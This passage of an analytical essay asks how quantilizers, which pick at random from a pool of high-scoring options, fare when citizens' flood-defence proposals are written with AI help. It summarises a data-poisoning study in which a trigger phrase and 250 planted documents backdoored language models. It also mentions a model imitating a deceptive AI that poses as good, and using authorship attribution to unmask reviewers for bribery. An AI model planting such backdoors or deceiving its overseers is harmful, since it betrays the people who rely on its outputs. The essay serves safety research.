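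The limit of 4.3 bits doesn't apply to that earlier search. Suppose each author has an AI assistant write M drafts and submits the one with the highest score. Let D be the distribution of the drafts:

1. Taking the best of M drafts makes no draft more than M times as likely, so γ(a) ≤ M × D(a).
2. The quantilizer then multiplies this by at most 1/q, so Q(a) ≤ (M/q) × D(a).

The total is log₂(M) + log₂(1/q) bits. The quantilizer's guarantee relative to the submitted pool still holds, but the guarantee relative to ordinary drafts is M times weaker.

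In the following table, two drafts in 1,000 are harmful by accident, q is 5%, and every harmful draft outscores every harmless one.

| Drafts per author | Bits of search before submission | Harmful share of submissions | Chance of a harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2% | 4% |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0% | 40% |
| 25 | 4.6 | 4.9% | 98% |
| 100 | 6.6 | 18% | 100% |

Nobody in this example means harm. The authors each submit whichever of their drafts scores best, and in the worst case, 25 drafts each are enough to make the city's choice almost certainly harmful. If the score had nothing to do with hidden harm, the harmful share would stay at 0.2% however many drafts the authors produced. The real figure would depend on how often a very high score reflects an error in scoring. An assistant that keeps revising one draft to raise its score could go much further than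 sampling, and M wouldn't limit it.

Cost is unlikely to stop authors from scoring many drafts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) had AI models judge who wrote texts averaging about 750 words. At standard prices, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 texts. Even if scoring a full flood plan cost a hundred times as much, scoring 1,000 drafts would cost $2,700, while a finalist's place is worth $200,000.

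### The score, the crowd and the record

Authors can search this way only if they can estimate the score. If they know that an AI model will read their proposals, they can test them on a similar model first. This preview is less useful if the selector's model is private or has unusual instructions, but authors may still learn what AI reviewers tend to rate highly.

Authors are also less independent if many of them use the same few assistants. Desai and colleagues cite several studies that found that different AI models write very similarly. They also found that current models attributed at least 89% of the texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Anthropic's Claude. This is consistent with reports that the Chinese developers trained on Claude's outputs. Authors who use different companies' assistants may therefore still get related advice. Similar style is a reason not to count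 the models' users as independent, though it doesn't prove that the models share blind spots about pumps.

Suppose 400 of the 1,000 authors use the same assistant, which has a 0.5% chance of putting the same harmful flaw in every flood plan it writes. That averages two harmful proposals in 1,000, as before. The city may even fail less often, because the maximum chance of a harmful choice falls from 4% to 0.5%. But if the flaw is present, the affected plans could fill all 50 places, and drawing again wouldn't help. Other cities whose residents use the assistant would have the same flaw in their proposals that year. Anyone who planted the flaw deliberately would have a planted share of 40% without submitting a proposal.

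People could never learn much about rare harms from the record of ordinary human plans. To be 95% confident that no more than two flood defence plans in 1,000 are harmful, a city would have to follow about 1,500 randomly chosen plans until the defences went out of use and find no harm from any of them, but few cities have built that many.

Such a record would also describe plans that people wrote without AI. Researchers who measure AI use in scientific papers have a similar problem, because they need to know how often certain words would appear if language models didn't exist. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026) quotes an astronomy study's explanation that nobody has been able to observe this frequency since November 2022, so it can only be modeled. Similarly, a city can no longer observe how much harm today's authors would do without AI.

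### Three meanings of "human"

A selector that accepts only human proposals might require that a person submitted the proposal, that a person conceived it, or that a model predicted people would propose it, and these requirements offer different protection.

We learn the least about a proposal's content from knowing that a person submitted it. Even the name on a proposal can be false. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) mentions AI-generated articles falsely attributed to real researchers.

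Whether a person conceived the proposal is closer to what Taylor and Kosoy had in mind, because the limits of human imagination apply to whoever had the ideas. Desai and colleagues separate a text's ideas, meaning what the author decided to say, from its prose. A resident might devise a barrier and have an AI model describe it, or describe an AI model's barrier in their own words. Only the first plan comes from a human search. An AI system may have compared thousands of alternatives to find the second, even though a person wrote the prose.

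The third kind of human proposal comes from a model that imitates people. Nobody submits anything, so there are no strategic submitters. It also raises the researcher Wei Dai's question about where a quantilizer's base distribution comes from. A model that predicts a person very well should assign almost all the probability to one action. If it predicts badly, the other options reflect the model's errors more than they reflect the person.

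Suppose the model gives one flood plan 99% of the weight, and q is 5%. The quantilizer then chooses that plan at least 80% of the time, so it is little better than imitation. It chooses from the remaining 1% as much as 20% of the time. If those options are errors that happen to score well, they do as much damage as strategic proposals that make up 1% of the pool.

The person who replied to Dai admitted to having no great answer, but suggested that people could have made many other plans and often didn't only because they thought of something else first. A model could therefore predict what someone would do under slightly different conditions, such as seeing the options in another order or having just thought of a random word. Together, these predictions would form the base distribution. The person conceded that this can go wrong, since imagining a slightly warmer room, for example, is a bad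 way to vary a decision about whether to wear a jacket.

A pool of real submissions is a more direct answer to Dai's question, because a thousand people differ in what they know and want. This variety is an advantage over a model of one person, as long as the people's assistants don't make their submissions alike.

Models of human text have a further problem when the text includes AI writing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) gives the example of an extraordinarily good chess game. In 1990, the players were most likely exceptional humans, but by 2022 they were almost certainly computers. Similarly, if we ask a model to predict an outstanding flood plan, it may predict what an AI system would write. Quantilizing makes this worse because it selects for high scores. If AI systems wrote 10% of the plans, and each of their plans is ten times as likely as a human one to reach the top 5%,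 then AI systems wrote about 53% of the plans in the top 5%.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a prompt that asks for the plan of a good and extremely capable person. The model might instead imitate someone who only believes they are good. With a small enough q, it might imitate a deceptive AI system that poses as a good person. One commenter thought the statistical trade-off between safety and selection mattered less than the possibility that the training text was already unsafe.

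### Planting documents in a model's training data

Someone could make the training text unsafe on purpose. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this takes (Souly, Rando et al., 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training data. Each planted document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack succeeded if the trained model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

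The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. The absolute number also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one of the planted behaviours.

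This differs from a submitted pool, where the risk depends on the planted share. At q = 5%, planters need 50 of 1,000 proposals, or 50,000 of a million, to fill every finalist place, so honest submissions dilute the planted ones. In these experiments, extra clean text gave the model almost no protection. If a selector replaces a submitted pool with a model's predictions, far fewer planted documents may therefore be enough to pose a risk.

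Souly and colleagues planted behaviour that was easy to recognize, and the largest model they trained from scratch was small by current standards. Nobody has shown that 250 documents can make a model recommend subtly dangerous pumps. An attacker would also need a trigger that the city's request is bound to contain, perhaps the name of the river.

### How much of the submitted text is AI-written

There are no comparable figures for flood plans, but researchers have estimated AI use in several kinds of scientific writing. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Kobak, 2026) uses changes in word frequency to estimate it in open-access biomedical papers. *AI in journals, conferences, and submissions* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) gives a range for economics. Other figures, including those in Abrishami's *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* and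 *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*, count only papers whose authors acknowledge using AI.

| Papers | Signs of AI writing | AI use acknowledged by authors |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers, end of 2025 | 89% | |
| Astronomy preprints, 2026 | More than 50% | A tiny fraction |
| Economics working papers, summer 2026 | 25–50% | |
| Biology preprints | | 17% |
| Mathematics preprints, August 2026 | | 25% |

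*Almost every biomedical paper now uses AI* (Monnerat, 2026) reports that the share of biomedical papers using AI rose from 52% in 2024 to 77% over all of 2025. AI use was more common in countries where most people aren't native English speakers, at 72% compared with 37% elsewhere. Many of these authors may have wanted help only with their English, and the method can't distinguish a corrected sentence from a ghostwritten section.

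The origin of the ideas matters more for safety. Kobak found signs of AI in 68% of paragraphs from discussion sections and 32% of those from methods sections, which suggests that authors use it more for interpretation than for describing what they did. In mathematics, 6% of the August preprints credited AI with a substantial research contribution, whereas in April only 4% had acknowledged any AI use. Authors may have become more willing to acknowledge AI as well as more likely to use it.

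### Checking who wrote a proposal

Detectors have become very good at recognizing AI prose. Desai and colleagues tested ten AI models on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of the fully AI-written ones and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human documents.

Detectors are less reliable when a person rewords an AI model's ideas. In a smaller sample of stories that people had retold in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 still recognized AI ideas in 98% of the texts, but the other leading models did so in 30% to 80%. IdeaLens, a detector built for this purpose, reached 68%. A flood plan contains much more technical detail than these stories, and precise detail is one of the features that detectors associate with human ideas.

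Even a perfect detector of AI-written proposals could make the city less safe, because rejecting those proposals removes honest authors who wanted help with their writing but not a firm that can afford human writers. Suppose 80% of the 990 honest authors used AI, while the firm paid people to write its ten planted proposals without it. If the selector rejects everything AI-written, 198 honest proposals remain. The planted share rises from 1% to 4.8%, and the maximum chance of choosing a planted proposal at q = 5% rises from 20% to 96%.

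Selectors can ask authors to declare their AI use instead. PLOS Medicine (2026) updated its policies on this in December, and Goldsmith-Pinkham describes a rule at the *Journal of Econometrics* that requires authors to name the tool, state its purpose and accept full responsibility. But *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* cites large-scale evidence that such policies have not produced reliable disclosure. Telescoper, who edits an astronomy journal, says authors who declare AI use tend to understate it. People who hide a harmful clause in a proposal would presumably also lie about their AI use.

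Supervised drafting would stop authors from consulting an AI model while they write. That may be practical for an essay, but less so for a flood plan, which takes months of work with maps and engineering software. Authors could also memorize an AI model's plan before they entered the room, so supervision can't establish where an idea came from.

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) proposes a supervised test that the author takes after finishing the manuscript. An AI model reads the manuscript and generates questions that ask the author to spot a planted error, explain an unstated reason for a choice, define a background concept, or describe conditions under which the method would fail. In a trial, 31 researchers each answered eight questions about one of their own papers and eight about an unfamiliar paper, with 15 minutes for each set.

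The scores separated the two kinds of paper well, with an AUC of 0.90, so a randomly chosen score on someone's own paper would exceed a randomly chosen score on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. But the test measures understanding rather than authorship. Payan and colleagues point out that an expert could pass without having written the paper, and that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate evidence. The firm's engineer, for example, would probably do very well on a test about the rigged pumps.

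### What a human author still adds

A selector that can't establish who conceived a proposal can still require a person to take responsibility for it. Payan and colleagues found that *Science*, ICLR, ICML and others hold human authors responsible for all content, whatever tools they used. How well this requirement works depends on whether anyone will trace the harm and whether the penalty is large enough. If the firm keeps its $10 million contract regardless, and the harm has a one-in-four chance of being discovered, the fine must exceed $40 million to make planting the proposal unprofitable. The random draw doesn't change this figure, because the firm gets neither the contract nor the fine unless the selector picks its plan. A resident who lent the firm a name couldn't pay that much, so the penalty has to fall on whoever benefits.

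Limiting the total weight of each person's proposals also makes sense, whoever wrote them, because an AI system can produce a million plans overnight but can't produce a million residents to submit them. Someone could still get around the limit by submitting proposals under other people's names.

AI models might help detect when one person uses several names. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5.2 single comments by Reddit users, and it named the right account for 31% of them, and for 69% of those by very active users. It also identified who wrote 55% of about 15,000 confidential ICML reviews. But the method depends on how much of someone's writing the model has seen. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly attributed none of the 91 stories by unfamiliar writers. Most residents who enter a flood competition are equally unfamiliar, and rewriting a text with AI makes its author even harder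 to identify. A firm could also use the same ability to identify anonymous reviewers and offer them bribes.

Finally, a person who has to answer for a plan has a reason to understand it, and a plan that its author can explain is easier for other people to check. The city can require someone to answer for a plan and explain it even when an AI system wrote all of it. Participants in the trial by Payan and colleagues thought that deep questions about minor details gave better evidence of understanding than questions about a paper's overall significance. The maintenance annex is such a detail. If an honest resident's assistant had written a clause like the firm's, the resident might discover it while preparing for the interview. The firm's engineer already knows about the clause and would have to lie about it to the city in person.
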